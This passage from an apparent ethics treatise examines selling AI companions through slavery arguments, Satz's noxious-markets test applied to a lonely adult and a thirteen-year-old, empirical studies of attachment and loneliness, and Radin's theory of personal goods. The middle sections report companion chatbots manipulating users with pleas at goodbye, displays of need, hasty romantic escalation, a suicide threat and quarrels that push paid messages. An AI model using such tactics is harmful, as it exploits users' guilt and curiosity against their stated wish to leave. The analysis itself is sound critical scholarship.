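### Would a true AI friend be a slave?

The remaining candidate is the companion itself. Klingsheim (2025), in *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, thinks that present systems cannot care about anyone. She then asks what would follow if later ones could:

1. A friend must be capable of genuine interest and care of its own.
2. Anything with that capacity is a person, or significantly like one.
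3. A person whom others sell and use is a slave.
4. For the foreseeable future, people will make AI systems in order to sell them.
5. So AI systems that can be friends will be slaves.
6. A slave and an owner can have at best a badly compromised friendship.

In her example, Anya buys a system called Em for companionship. Em comes to care for her, and Anya likes Em too, but she wants a new car and decides to sell Em. The sale looks sinister because Em has the capacities that make her worth having as a friend.

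In the best-known reply, *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) agrees that it would be wrong to enslave a robot with a mind like ours, but holds that slavery means forcing someone to work against their will. Throwing a stick for a retriever that enjoys fetching doesn't wrong the dog. Petersen thinks that if engineers built an intelligent robot that loved doing laundry from the moment it existed, its owner could let it do the laundry without doing anything wrong. He excludes cases in which someone alters an existing person's desires to make them servile. That exclusion could matter for companions, because a provider that retrained a system that already cared about things might be altering its desires in this way.

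Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, sets aside the usual objections to servitude by imagining AI servants that are happy, free to leave and never asked to do anything immoral. He doesn't assume that anyone owns them. He still argues that creating them impairs their autonomy, because a being that wants only what someone else wants hardly governs itself. He compares such a being to a wife who buys the clothes her husband likes and invites the guests he chooses, though even she has some wishes of her own. He also objects to people choosing a servant's desires to suit themselves. He concludes that, all else being equal, people should not create such servants.

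Petersen's reply works better for systems that do laundry than for systems that offer friendship. If Em is attached to Anya, selling Em goes against her will, which makes her a slave by Petersen's own definition. If engineers design Em not to mind who owns her, she was probably never much attached to Anya. A provider could avoid the problem by never selling or replacing such a system, though that would be an unusual promise for a software company to make.

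The 2025 paper *Ethically Enslaving AI* defends keeping conscious AI as property for a transitional period, with protections for its welfare. In her account of basic interests, Satz says a benign dictator could meet all her welfare needs, but people also have an interest in helping to decide what happens to them. This suggests that welfare protections would not be enough for conscious AI, because as property it would still have no say in what happens to it.

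The slavery argument depends on capacities that Klingsheim denies to current systems, and Bales also assumes that present AI raises no such concern. For now, the argument gives no reason to decline any of the services. Some providers advertise companions that love their users, and the argument would give a reason to decline if a later companion really could.

### Two subscribers

Satz's test is easier to judge when applied to particular cases. Colin is 52, works nights in a warehouse and has lived alone since his divorce. Josie is thirteen. Both subscribe to the same companion app for twenty dollars a month, and Josie's father pays for hers. The app's character listens, remembers what they tell it and says it loves them. To keep the example simple, the app has no advertisements, no sexual content and no pleas to stay online.

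| Parameter | Colin | Josie |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agency | Moderate | High |
| Vulnerability | Moderate, rising over time | High |
| Extreme harm to the individual | Low | Uncertain, possibly high |
| Extreme harm to society | Unknown, probably low | Unknown, more worrying |

Colin knows that he is talking to software and knows what it costs. He doesn't know how the company has tuned the character, or how he would feel about losing it next year, so his agency is moderately weak. Josie knows less and has little experience of love to compare with the companion. Her father bought it, and he sees the monthly charge but not the conversations. At thirteen, she has just grown too old to be covered by the main American law on children's online privacy, but turning thirteen has not made her a good judge of such a product.

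Colin's loneliness makes him vulnerable. His score is moderate for now because he can choose among many apps and can afford this one, but leaving will get harder as his history with the character grows. Josie may not be lonely at all. She scores high because Satz also counts very unequal capacities to understand the terms of a trade as a form of vulnerability. That inequality is also largely why her agency is weak, so her high scores for vulnerability and weak agency shouldn't count as separate evidence against the sale.

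Colin's subscription doesn't threaten his basic interests. Twenty dollars won't ruin him, and a conversation after work may do him good. Figueroa recounts that a Belgian man allegedly took his own life in 2023 after long exchanges with a chatbot, and there have been other terrible cases involving adults. These reports justify safeguards, but they don't show that a subscription like Colin's usually does extreme harm. Better evidence from experiments on dependence could raise his score.

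For Josie, the possible harm is more serious. A Florida teenager killed himself after what his mother described as intense exchanges with a chatbot that allegedly encouraged self-harm. She sued, and in January 2026 the parties reported a settlement in principle before any final ruling on the merits, so the case does not establish what caused his death. Josie also faces a slower risk to her agency. Satz stresses that children aren't born able to weigh alternatives or to see themselves as people whose choices matter, and that they need others to help them learn. A character that agrees with Josie every evening might teach her little of this, but we can only guess whether it would hold her back.

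The last parameter applies to the general practice, because one subscription can't damage society. Satz makes this kind of argument about child labour: one poor family may gain by sending its children to work, but when many do so, adult wages fall and other parents can no longer afford to keep their children at home. She also says that equals must see each other as people with claims of their own. An AI companion has no such claims. Colin is unlikely to forget that other people do, because he learned it long ago, but Josie is still learning it, as are the many other teenagers who use companions regularly. The effect on their generation could be serious or negligible, and a provider shouldn't claim to know which.

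Colin's scores justify limits on the sale. The company could explain plainly how the character works, give notice before changing it, and let him take his history elsewhere. Information would help Josie less, because she lacks the experience to use it. The company has good reason not to sell her a character that says it loves her. The case against selling her everyday listening is weaker, because the score for possible harm to her is so uncertain.

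### Where is the cut-off?

Many people would give Colin and Josie different scores, and Satz offers no way to settle the matter. Brouwer objects that weak agency and vulnerability are everywhere. Some people who buy fast food don't understand what it will do to their health, and some who buy fruit are very poor, yet hardly anyone finds these markets noxious. He wants a criterion for when weak agency or vulnerability matters.

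Brouwer cites a simpler proposal from a reviewer, Claassen, that weak agency and vulnerability make a market noxious only when they lead to extreme harm. The two outcome parameters alone would then decide whether a market is noxious. Colin's subscription would pass this test, but so would harmless frauds and toys marketed to toddlers, and Satz objects to deception and to products aimed at young children even when they do no serious harm. Brouwer accepts that such cases exist, but complains that Satz's framework doesn't help anyone recognise new ones.

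Satz concedes that she has set no numerical cut-off and that reasonable people will disagree. She can answer that the scores still help in choosing a remedy. Colin's provider, for example, doesn't need to know whether his market counts as noxious before it explains the product better.

DiPaola and Calo suggest something closer to a criterion, which is that it is wrong to take advantage of vulnerable people and also wrong to make people vulnerable in order to do so. A greengrocer who charges poor customers an honest price does neither, but a companion company that hides advertisements in conversation profits from ignorance it has created. Fast food falls somewhere in between. This doesn't give an exact threshold either, but it focuses on what the seller has done, which is easier to check than how lonely a buyer is.

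Brouwer also argues that nobody can score a market without knowing its rules. If someone invented cars today and sold them with no traffic laws, driving tests or safety standards, the market would do terribly on Satz's test. Scores for companions depend on rules too. Colin's moderate score for vulnerability assumes that the company may alter his character whenever it likes. A rule requiring the company to give notice and let users take his history with them if they leave would lower that score.

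### What would happen without the market

Semrau (2017) makes a deeper objection in *A Mistake in the Commodification Debate*, arguing that Satz draws a conclusion about a whole market from an examination of its transactions. He calls a judgment about the transactions a constitutive assessment. To justify closing or regulating a market, he says, one must make a comparative assessment, which compares the world with that market to the best available world without it. He makes the same objection to Brennan and Jaworski, who defend markets by showing that the transactions can be acceptable.

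His argument assumes only that no theory should recommend something it expects to make matters worse by its own standard. In one example, he supposes that prostitution damages the conditions people need to value sex as a shared gift. Pressing a button would end prostitution, but sex robots would replace it and do even more damage. Anyone who objects to prostitution on that ground should not press the button, however bad each transaction is.

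Semrau's more realistic example is kidney sales. A study in Chennai, India, found that most people who had sold a kidney regretted it and were no better off financially. Semrau replies that this doesn't yet justify a ban, because a desperate person who can't sell a kidney may turn to dangerous work or crime, and the study didn't compare selling with those options. He adds that mistaken bans are likely to do the most harm to the most desperate people, because all their options are bad.

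In Colin's case, even if every conversation did him a little harm, closing the market would help him only if he spent the time on something better, such as ringing his brother, rather than something worse, such as drinking. Some people like him might pay for human chat instead, which would create more work like Asia's at five cents a message. Companions could also replace that work, sparing some people a miserable job but leaving others without an income. Judging Colin's conversations one by one would miss these effects.

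Satz has a good answer to part of the objection. She says that banning a noxious market can be worse than allowing it, judged by the same values that condemn the market, and that the right policy depends on the alternatives. Her argument about child labour and wages is comparative, since it concerns the choices parents would have if nobody could hire children. Semrau quotes her warning about bans but thinks it leaves her theory unable to guide action. His own standard has a similar difficulty, because a full comparative assessment requires knowledge of the entire market system. Nobody has that knowledge for AI companions, and providers have to decide what to sell without it.

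Refusing one customer doesn't close the market, so a single provider only needs to compare serving that person with what they are likely to do instead. Josie might go to a less careful app or text a friend she will see at school the next morning. Colin comes home from work when most of his friends are asleep, so he would have fewer people to text.

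## Services that build dependence

A companion could cheer Colin up after every shift and still leave him with fewer people to ring a year later. Whether it does depends partly on which services the app provides. He signed up for everyday warmth and listening, but once he has grown fond of the character, the provider can add emotional appeals to stay or spend money, which are much harder to defend.

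### Attachment, heavy use and harmful dependence

Colin is attached to his companion if he looks forward to talking to it, turns to it for comfort and would be sad to lose it. People are attached to their sisters and their dogs in the same way, and are mostly better off for it. He is a heavy user if he talks to it for three hours a night, which might be good or bad for him. He is harmfully dependent if he keeps going back although he wants to cut down, or although he is losing sleep, money or friends and no longer gets much out of it.

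A person can be in one of these conditions without the others. A widow who talks to a companion for ten minutes before bed may be deeply attached to it without being a heavy user, and a bored student may spend whole afternoons talking to characters he would not miss.

Researchers' scales don't neatly separate ordinary attachment from harmful dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Its measure of "emotional dependence" covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, so it includes a good deal of ordinary attachment. Its measure of "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences, is closer to harmful dependence.

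*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. A gambler may want to play more while enjoying it less. If the same thing happens to Colin, that is a better warning sign than the hours he spends with his companion.

### How the bond forms

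AI companions are always available, which is much of their appeal. In *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) interviewed 16 users, mostly women, of an AI boyfriend on the Chinese social app Soul, and found that constant availability and freedom from judgment had first drawn them in. Constant availability is an advantage for someone whose friends are asleep when they get home, but it also means that the companion never needs to end a conversation to sleep.

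*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* draws on interviews with 16 people who had begun an AI romance between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Six of the relationships had ended. Participants described characters that kept ending their turns with another question. One man told his companion he felt low, talked about it, and said her words had helped. The conversation could have stopped there, but the character asked whether what he now felt was "a soft warmth, or just relief".

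Memory can make this attention feel personal. One woman in the same study said that when her companion brought up a small detail from days earlier, it felt as though he had cared enough to remember. Lai and Cheon's interviewees, however, often had to remind the AI boyfriend of past conversations. People also formed such bonds with far cruder software than today's. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, collected 14,081 forum comments about faults in Replika from 2017 to 2021, and about half contained words of intimacy such as "I love" or "trust". In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, giving the model a memory of earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes. But that trial lasted only a month, and a memory that holds a year of someone's life may matter more.

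Companions also push the relationship forward. One chatbot wrote an essay on a topic it was discussing with a participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, and thanked "my human partner" at the end. When she asked what it meant, it asked whether she would be willing, and the romance began. Another participant's character took her to an imaginary playground and more or less proposed. Many of Lai and Cheon's interviewees disliked this haste. They expected a relationship to develop gradually, but the AI boyfriend used pet names from the first or second exchange.

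Another technique is to agree with users, who often welcome it. One woman's companion always took her side against her boyfriend, so she went to it more often.

Displays of need are different because they call on the user to reassure the companion. In the same study, a companion repeatedly asked a woman whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. Another participant complained that he was tired of studying. His companion replied that this made her wonder whether he would stop talking to her once his life improved, and he ended up comforting her.

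*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* offers a framework for connecting this sort of behaviour to harm. It links a cause, such as training a model to maximise engagement, to a trait of the companion, and that trait to a harm, such as reduced autonomy. One trait is that the relationship has no natural end. A human friendship may fade when one friend moves away or has a baby, but a companion can stay until somebody deletes it. The paper quotes a Replika user who realised that his companion's existence relied on his talking to her, and worried that without him she would curl up in a corner of her virtual space forever. The paper's other traits include anxious attachment and a tendency to make users feel protective.

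The paper presents all of these chains as hypotheses. Experiments have since tested some related claims and found that a friendlier model makes people more attached and that pleading prolongs a conversation. The profit motive may produce the pleading, but this is still a hypothesis. The paper recognises that the training data could also be responsible, since fiction is full of clingy lovers. It is plausible that endless relationships make people less able to run their own lives, but this is also still a hypothesis.

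### Relief from loneliness

There is good evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness, at least for the hour or so after a conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured people's loneliness before and after a single session. Talking to an AI companion reduced it about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a separate experiment, the relief recurred over a week of use. Participants also underestimated how much the companion would help, so people who have never tried one may underestimate what others get from it.

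De Freitas and colleagues compared an empathetic companion with a less empathetic assistant and a very basic chatbot to find out why the companion relieved loneliness. Feeling heard, meaning the sense that someone has received your words with attention and respect, explained the relief better than conversational skill did. A provider that removed the companion's warmth to make it safer would therefore probably remove much of the benefit.

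*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which people who texted an AI companion every day got less relief from loneliness than people who texted a randomly chosen peer. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may have had no memory of earlier sessions. The same paper cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. That figure can't be checked without a comparison group, but even if it is only partly right, the benefit is important.

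*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial in which students at several institutions were randomly assigned to an AI wellbeing app or a control group. After six weeks, the app's users reported more positive feelings, a modest effect of about a third of a standard deviation. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among those with the app. The app was built to improve wellbeing, so these results are a poor guide to the effects of apps built to retain customers, but they do show that regular conversation with software need not leave people more isolated.

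### What happens over weeks and months

Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative trial of warmth itself. They made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to intensely friendly, using steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity directly instead of instructing it in words. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or government policy.

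The friendlier versions made people more attached. Compared with the colder ones, they raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and the wish to seek AI companionship in future by about as much. People found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging at the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement fades in good marriages too, but partners in those marriages tend to understand each other better over time, while people in the study felt less understood as the month went on. The friendlier versions made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

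Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence because they had come to want the AI more and like it less. This isn't a diagnosis. The study measured wanting by sadness when conversations ended, and with ratings this noisy some people would fit the pattern by chance. Comparing friendly and cold versions of the AI is more useful. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a friendly version instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 among people who also discussed personal matters. Another 45% of participants came to both like and want the AI more, as one would expect of a harmless attachment.

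Attachment was strongest at moderate levels of friendliness, and the most effusive version put people off. A provider that tuned a companion purely for retention would therefore probably make it moderately friendly rather than effusive. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a good part of the way to that level.

Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomised whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. People who chose to spend longer with it ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. The links were statistically clear but modest, with regression coefficients for daily time of 0.10 for emotional dependence, 0.04 for problematic use and 0.03 for loneliness.

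Participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond the required minimum, so these results don't show that longer use caused the loneliness. Someone having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more and see other people less. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but the study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the fall could have had other causes. The results also complicate the idea that warmth increases dependence. By the end, participants who heard an emotionally expressive voice were less dependent than those who typed, and those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

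The average participant spent just over five minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. If Colin talks for three hours a night, he is far outside the range that anyone tested.

An AI's agreement seems to affect how people feel about human company more than how much of it they seek. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans assigned to four groups. Three groups discussed personal matters with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the fourth had no AI. Those with the affirming AI were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent just as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all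 three styles without labels, and 55% chose the affirming one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

The effect was only a fifth of a point, and three weeks is a short period, but the result suggests how a companion could make friends seem disappointing without taking up time a person would have spent with them. Colin's brother, for example, interrupts, forgets what Colin told him last week and sometimes thinks Colin is in the wrong.

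The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 people who already used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had stayed heavily engaged spent less time with people in person and reported lower wellbeing. But the study measured time with people only in the second survey, so isolation may have led to the heavy use. The estimated effects on wellbeing were also very small, at two or three hundredths of a standard deviation. Almost a quarter of those who replied had stopped using Character.AI altogether, which counts against the claim that companions are impossible to leave.

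In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group saw more people in person. Yet 84% of participants mainly used ChatGPT for productivity, and only about 3% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants had gone back to asking friends, relatives and colleagues the questions they would have put to a chatbot.

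So software can displace human contact without offering any affection. This weakens the case against companions in particular, because the displacement might continue even if a provider removed all the warmth. If a small loss of contact is reason enough to refuse Colin his evening conversation, it is also reason enough to object to the assistant that helps him fix his boiler.

### How relief and dependence can both be real

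*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* defines a companion as harmful if it leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The same app could be harmful by the second comparison but not the first. De Freitas and colleagues compared a companion with YouTube or with doing nothing, and it did well. Ibrahim and colleagues compared one kind of AI with another, and the flattering kind did slightly worse.

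The studies also measure loneliness at different times. Loneliness prompts people to look for company, as hunger prompts them to look for food. Suppose Colin comes home feeling low and would have messaged his brother, but he talks to his AI companion, feels better and doesn't send the message. A researcher who measured his loneliness before and after talking would record an improvement that night and the next. After some months, his brother has got out of the habit of ringing, so Colin starts each evening lonelier than he used to and values the conversation more, even though talking to the companion may never have made him feel worse.

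This account is also a hypothesis. The trials support only parts of it, and none lasted longer than six weeks. Zhao and colleagues found that people who stopped using AI saw more of each other, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in time spent with others. A companion could also increase someone's contact with other people. One that gets Colin through a bad night may leave him well enough to ring his brother on Sunday, and one that asks about his brother might remind him to call.

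For most users, attachment to a listening companion looks fairly harmless, and the relief is worth having. A minority seems to develop a more harmful attachment. The evidence supports designing companions with that minority in mind, but not taking the service away from everyone else. Companions should let conversations end and not escalate faster than the user does, as *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* recommends.

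### What happens at goodbye

People often say goodbye to a companion before they close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chats, and in over half of some of the longest. A goodbye signals when a user is about to leave, and the most engaged users say it most often.

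To test how apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It held 200 conversations on each of six apps, saying goodbye after four exchanges. On the five ordinary companion apps, 37% of the replies used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.AI and 14% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

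The researchers themselves judged which replies were manipulative, and some of the replies they counted are mild. The most common type suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as a polite host might. Without that type, about a quarter of all replies would still count as manipulative. Some of these implied that the character would suffer, and others described the character physically holding the user back.

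The audit doesn't show that anyone at these companies wrote the pleading lines on purpose. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates, carried advertisements and so could gain when people stayed longer, but Chai also carried them and had the lowest rate of the five. Whether or not the pleading was intended, a provider can run the same test on its own product in an afternoon, and if it leaves the pleading in after that, it has chosen to keep it.

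In the main experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot called Jessie for fifteen minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" before the user goes | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
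| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Protests that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every appeal kept people in the conversation longer, with the smallest effect about four tenths of a standard deviation. The promise of one more thing had an effect of a full standard deviation, which is large for a single sentence, and curiosity explained why people stayed for it. With the other appeals, anger explained some of the extra messages, as people wrote back to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effects. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, often softening their words to avoid offending the software.

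These participants had known Jessie for fifteen minutes and said goodbye because the experiment required it. People who need to be somewhere may be harder to detain. A year-long attachment may make users easier to detain, and guilt could affect them much more. A follow-up experiment found the same results for five-minute and fifteen-minute conversations, but neither is long enough to test the effects of a long attachment.

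The interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* give some idea of how it feels to end a relationship with an AI companion when the bond is real. One woman had downloaded Replika for support before an exam and decided to delete it afterwards. The farewell conversation, she said, "made me second-guess everything". Another tried to break up with a possessive character, and it threatened to kill itself. A user of the app had modelled that character on a mentally ill figure from a novel, so the threat may have come from the source material. The threat frightened her enough to make her wary of trying another AI relationship.

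Competition won't necessarily remove these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues showed the same replies to another 1,137 people and asked how they would react. Neediness and physical restraint made people want to quit the app and warn others about it. The promise of one more thing, which had kept people longest, did not increase either reaction compared with a neutral goodbye. A company that responded to complaints would therefore drop the first two tactics but keep the third.

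### What agreeing to the relationship covers

Colin agreed to an ongoing relationship with a warm character. That clearly includes the character being available at four in the morning and remembering his brother's name, since he would have asked for both. It probably also includes the character agreeing with him much of the time. Many people prefer an agreeable listener, and the harm measured so far is slight, though Colin should be able to ask for a franker character.

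Escalating the relationship is harder to justify. Accepting a character as a friend doesn't mean accepting it as a partner, so when the character declares itself Colin's partner, he has to either go along with it or turn it down. The provider can easily avoid this by letting him set the pace. It is worse for the character to display need, because it is then asking Colin to look after something that, as far as anyone can show, doesn't suffer. He may know this and still lie awake feeling that he has been unkind.

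Appealing to Colin to stay after he types goodnight can't be justified, even if he was happy with everything else. The best argument for selling him companionship is that he is an adult and the provider should respect his decisions, including the decision to go to bed. The provider can't cite his decision to subscribe in January as a reason to work against this one.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* distinguishes between what people want now and what they want on reflection, and gives the example of offering a cigarette to someone who craves one but hopes to quit. Most disputes about autonomy and addictive products involve this conflict, and the seller can at least say that the customer wanted the product. A seller whose AI companion appeals to a user to stay doesn't have that defense, because the user has just said that he wants to go.

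Persuading someone to stay respects his judgment when it gives him a reason, such as that the band is about to start. The appeals in the experiment mostly gave no reason and relied on people's reluctance to be rude, or on curiosity about a message that didn't yet exist. A provider might answer that Colin can close the app whenever he likes, and that people often persuade each other to stay for another drink, but this defence would be stronger if staying had been more fun than leaving. In the follow-up experiment, people who were promised one more thing were more curious than those who got an ordinary goodbye (68 against 52 on a 100-point scale after the longer chat), but they expected no more enjoyment from carrying on.

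Television cliffhangers make this objection harder to dismiss, since they also exploit curiosity and few people think they violate anyone's autonomy. But the chatbot's hook is less honest, because a scriptwriter has a next episode, whereas a chatbot of this kind makes up its "one more thing" only after the user asks to hear it. The companion also uses its hook in response to one person's attempt to leave, while every viewer gets the same cliffhanger at the same point. If a companion has something useful to add, such as the reminder Colin asked for about his dentist, it can include that in its goodbye.

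A companion's appeals to stay are objectionable even when nobody profits from them. If a free program on Colin's own computer begged him not to go, nobody would be exploiting him, but he would still be up at five in the morning reassuring it. Most objections to paid listening, by contrast, apply only when there is a business behind it.

Appeals to spend disappear in that comparison, because there is nothing to buy. In the paid version, these appeals combine pressure with a false need. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had an AI boyfriend who would angrily block her during quarrels, so that she had to win him back. The arguments used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more. The study compares companions with romance fraud, in which a swindler builds a relationship and then makes emotional requests for money. The analogy is imperfect, since she knew he was software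 and the company delivered the messages. But she was paying to end a quarrel that the product had started. A provider that needs the money can ask for it in its own name, by showing a notice that ten messages remain and what more would cost.

A companion's appeal to stay might be excusable if the user has asked for it. Some people enjoy melodrama, and Ruth, the retired bus driver, might ask for a jealous lover who sulks whenever she leaves. She would then be creating the scene rather than being manipulated by it. The provider could allow this if she had asked for it explicitly and could always end it with a plain instruction outside the story. Her silence wouldn't count as such a request, nor would her choice of a character someone else had written.

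### A friend who says she will miss you

People often say "I'll miss you" to each other, and it isn't usually considered manipulation. Suppose Colin's friend Maureen says it as he leaves for a new job. She is telling him something true about herself, and because her sadness matters in itself, it gives him a reason to call her or visit for a weekend, even if it doesn't give him a reason to stay. When an AI companion says it, Colin has no such reason if nobody will be sad. The words can then affect him only by making him feel as though someone will be.

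Maureen also says it while letting him go. If she said it every time he got up to leave her kitchen, and added that she had nothing else to live for, she would be pressuring him, and a sensible friend would tell him so. Human affection therefore does not generally excuse pleading. Many people guilt-trip those they love, and they are wrong to do it, though they are easier to forgive because they are often lonely or frightened. A provider has no such excuse, and it can repeat the line to millions of people and keep whichever wording makes them stay longest.

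By this standard, a companion that says "Goodnight, sleep well" does nothing wrong. "I'll miss you" at the end of a goodbye that lets Colin leave isn't much of an appeal to stay either, although there may be other reasons software shouldn't say it.

Maureen can also learn. If Colin tells her the comments make him feel guilty, she may be embarrassed and stop, because she would rather keep the friendship than get the extra half hour. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a woman told her AI companion to stop behaving in a way she disliked, and it apologised but then did it again.

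## Personal goods that may be given but not sold

Maureen can decide to change because Colin asks her to, but when his AI companion changes, its provider has changed it, usually for reasons unrelated to him. If the companion is a product like any other, a refund and a rival app would compensate him for whatever he has lost. Radin's 1987 article on market-inalienability offers a way to judge whether the companion is such a product.

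### Personal and fungible things

Radin calls property fungible when its owner would lose nothing by exchanging it for money or for something else of equal price. Property is personal when it has become part of how its owner lives and understands herself, so that no payment fully replaces it. A dealer's violins are fungible to the dealer, but a violin that a musician has played for thirty years is personal to her, even if it would sell for the same price.

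Some things are too close to a person to count as property at all. Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, explained the prevention of rape partly as a way of securing property rights in women's persons. He agrees that rape should be a crime, but Radin objects to his reasoning, because anyone who weighs the victim's costs against the rapist's benefits has already accepted that rape can benefit somebody. She calls this way of talking market rhetoric, and she thinks it can damage people's understanding of themselves even when nobody pays anything.

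Radin's theory rests on three overlapping aspects of being a person. Freedom is the power to choose for oneself. Identity is having a self that holds together and continues over time. Contextuality is the need for relationships with other people and things, because people become distinct individuals only through their surroundings. The musician's violin is part of her surroundings, since she became the player she is by practising on it. If someone's surroundings help make her who she is, treating them as interchangeable treats part of her as interchangeable too. Radin includes work, religion, love, sexuality and friendship among the things that can be integral to a person. She doesn't deny that people can leave a job or a church and still be themselves, and she counts the ability to step back from one's surroundings as part of being a person.

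For Radin, something is personal only if a person's attachment to it is justifiable as well as strong, meaning that it fits a sound idea of how people flourish. She accepts people's attachment to their homes, because a home gives them a stable place to develop, but rejects a robber baron's attachment to a business empire he holds for power. People can also be attached to the right thing too much or in the wrong way, so harmful dependence on an AI companion would presumably fail her condition.

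Colin's ordinary attachment is a harder case. The record of what he has told the companion is easy to accept as personal, since it is much like a diary. The character is more doubtful. He has arranged his evenings around it and it comforts him, but a home is valuable partly because it is stable, and the provider can alter the character overnight. Yet faulting Colin for becoming attached to something so unreliable would reward the provider for making it unreliable. A tenant's attachment to her flat is not unjustified because the landlord could evict her, and many countries require landlords to give notice. Similarly, a provider that encourages people to become attached to a character has a reason to keep it more stable.

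### Three routes to a ban

Suppose something is personal and its owner wants to sell it anyway. Radin considers three arguments for stopping her.

The prophylactic argument treats the sale itself as a sign of coercion. Hardly anyone would freely sell themselves into slavery, so a law against all such sales protects freedom more reliably than an inquiry into each one. The argument is weaker when poverty forces people to sell, because a ban removes the income but leaves them poor. It barely applies to most companion services, because poverty cannot force software to provide them. Buying a service isn't much of a sign of coercion either, since most users pay little and many quit. The argument does apply to the people whose faces and voices some companions copy.

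The second argument, which Radin calls prohibition, holds that selling is bad in itself, or that a thing for sale is never the same as it would be if it were not for sale. She rejects it because it would condemn the sale of nuts and bolts as much as the sale of love. In *The Double Bind Revisited*, Panitch (2025) considers a narrower version that applies only to goods such as friendship. It holds that a friend who has to be paid is a lackey, and that a lover who has to be paid isn't in love. Panitch accepts this but thinks no law is needed, because people already know it and don't try to buy friends.

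AI companions cast some doubt on that last claim, since providers advertise friendship and people pay for it. But most of those buyers may know they are getting something else. Ruth's subscription, for example, hasn't spoiled a friendship, because the character would be no more of a friend if it were free. Whether money spoils professions of love is a separate dispute, but this argument is no reason to stop selling ordinary conversation.

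Radin answers the liberal question with her third argument, the domino theory. If selling a good would drive out a morally better unsold version, letting some people sell it takes the better version away from everybody. Blood donation is the standard example. A donor gives a stranger life or health when blood has no price, but once a pint sells for fifty dollars, the same donation amounts to a gift of fifty dollars, and the donor may not think it worth the trouble.

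The theory is most convincing when applied to babies. Radin argues that if babies could be legally sold, even parents who would never sell could hardly avoid knowing roughly what their child's sex, height and eye colour were worth, and the children would wonder about it too. For other goods, she asks how much it matters that people can still have the unsold version, and how likely the trade is to destroy it.

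### The double bind

Radin sees problems with both banning prostitution and leaving it to a free market. A ban takes income from women who may have no better way of earning it and exposes them to the dangers of an illegal trade. A free market may deepen their subordination and lead everyone to think of sex as merchandise. She calls this dilemma the double bind. Redistributing wealth and power would ease it, but lawmakers still need a policy in the meantime.

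Her answer is incomplete commodification. A woman could sell sex without committing a crime, but nobody could act as her pimp or recruit or train others for the trade, and advertising would probably be banned too. Radin calls this commodification incomplete because the people involved may find something in the encounter that the price doesn't capture, and because society recognises this by restricting the market around it. In *Trading in Controversy*, a review of her later book, Duxbury says that Radin still favoured decriminalising the sale of sexual services with safeguards, and was wary of domino arguments.

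This model doesn't fit AI companions well, because Radin tolerates the individual sale for the sake of the woman making it, and with an AI companion there is no such woman. A companion company resembles the organised part of the trade, which she would forbid. On a strict reading, her compromise would therefore treat AI companions more harshly than prostitutes.

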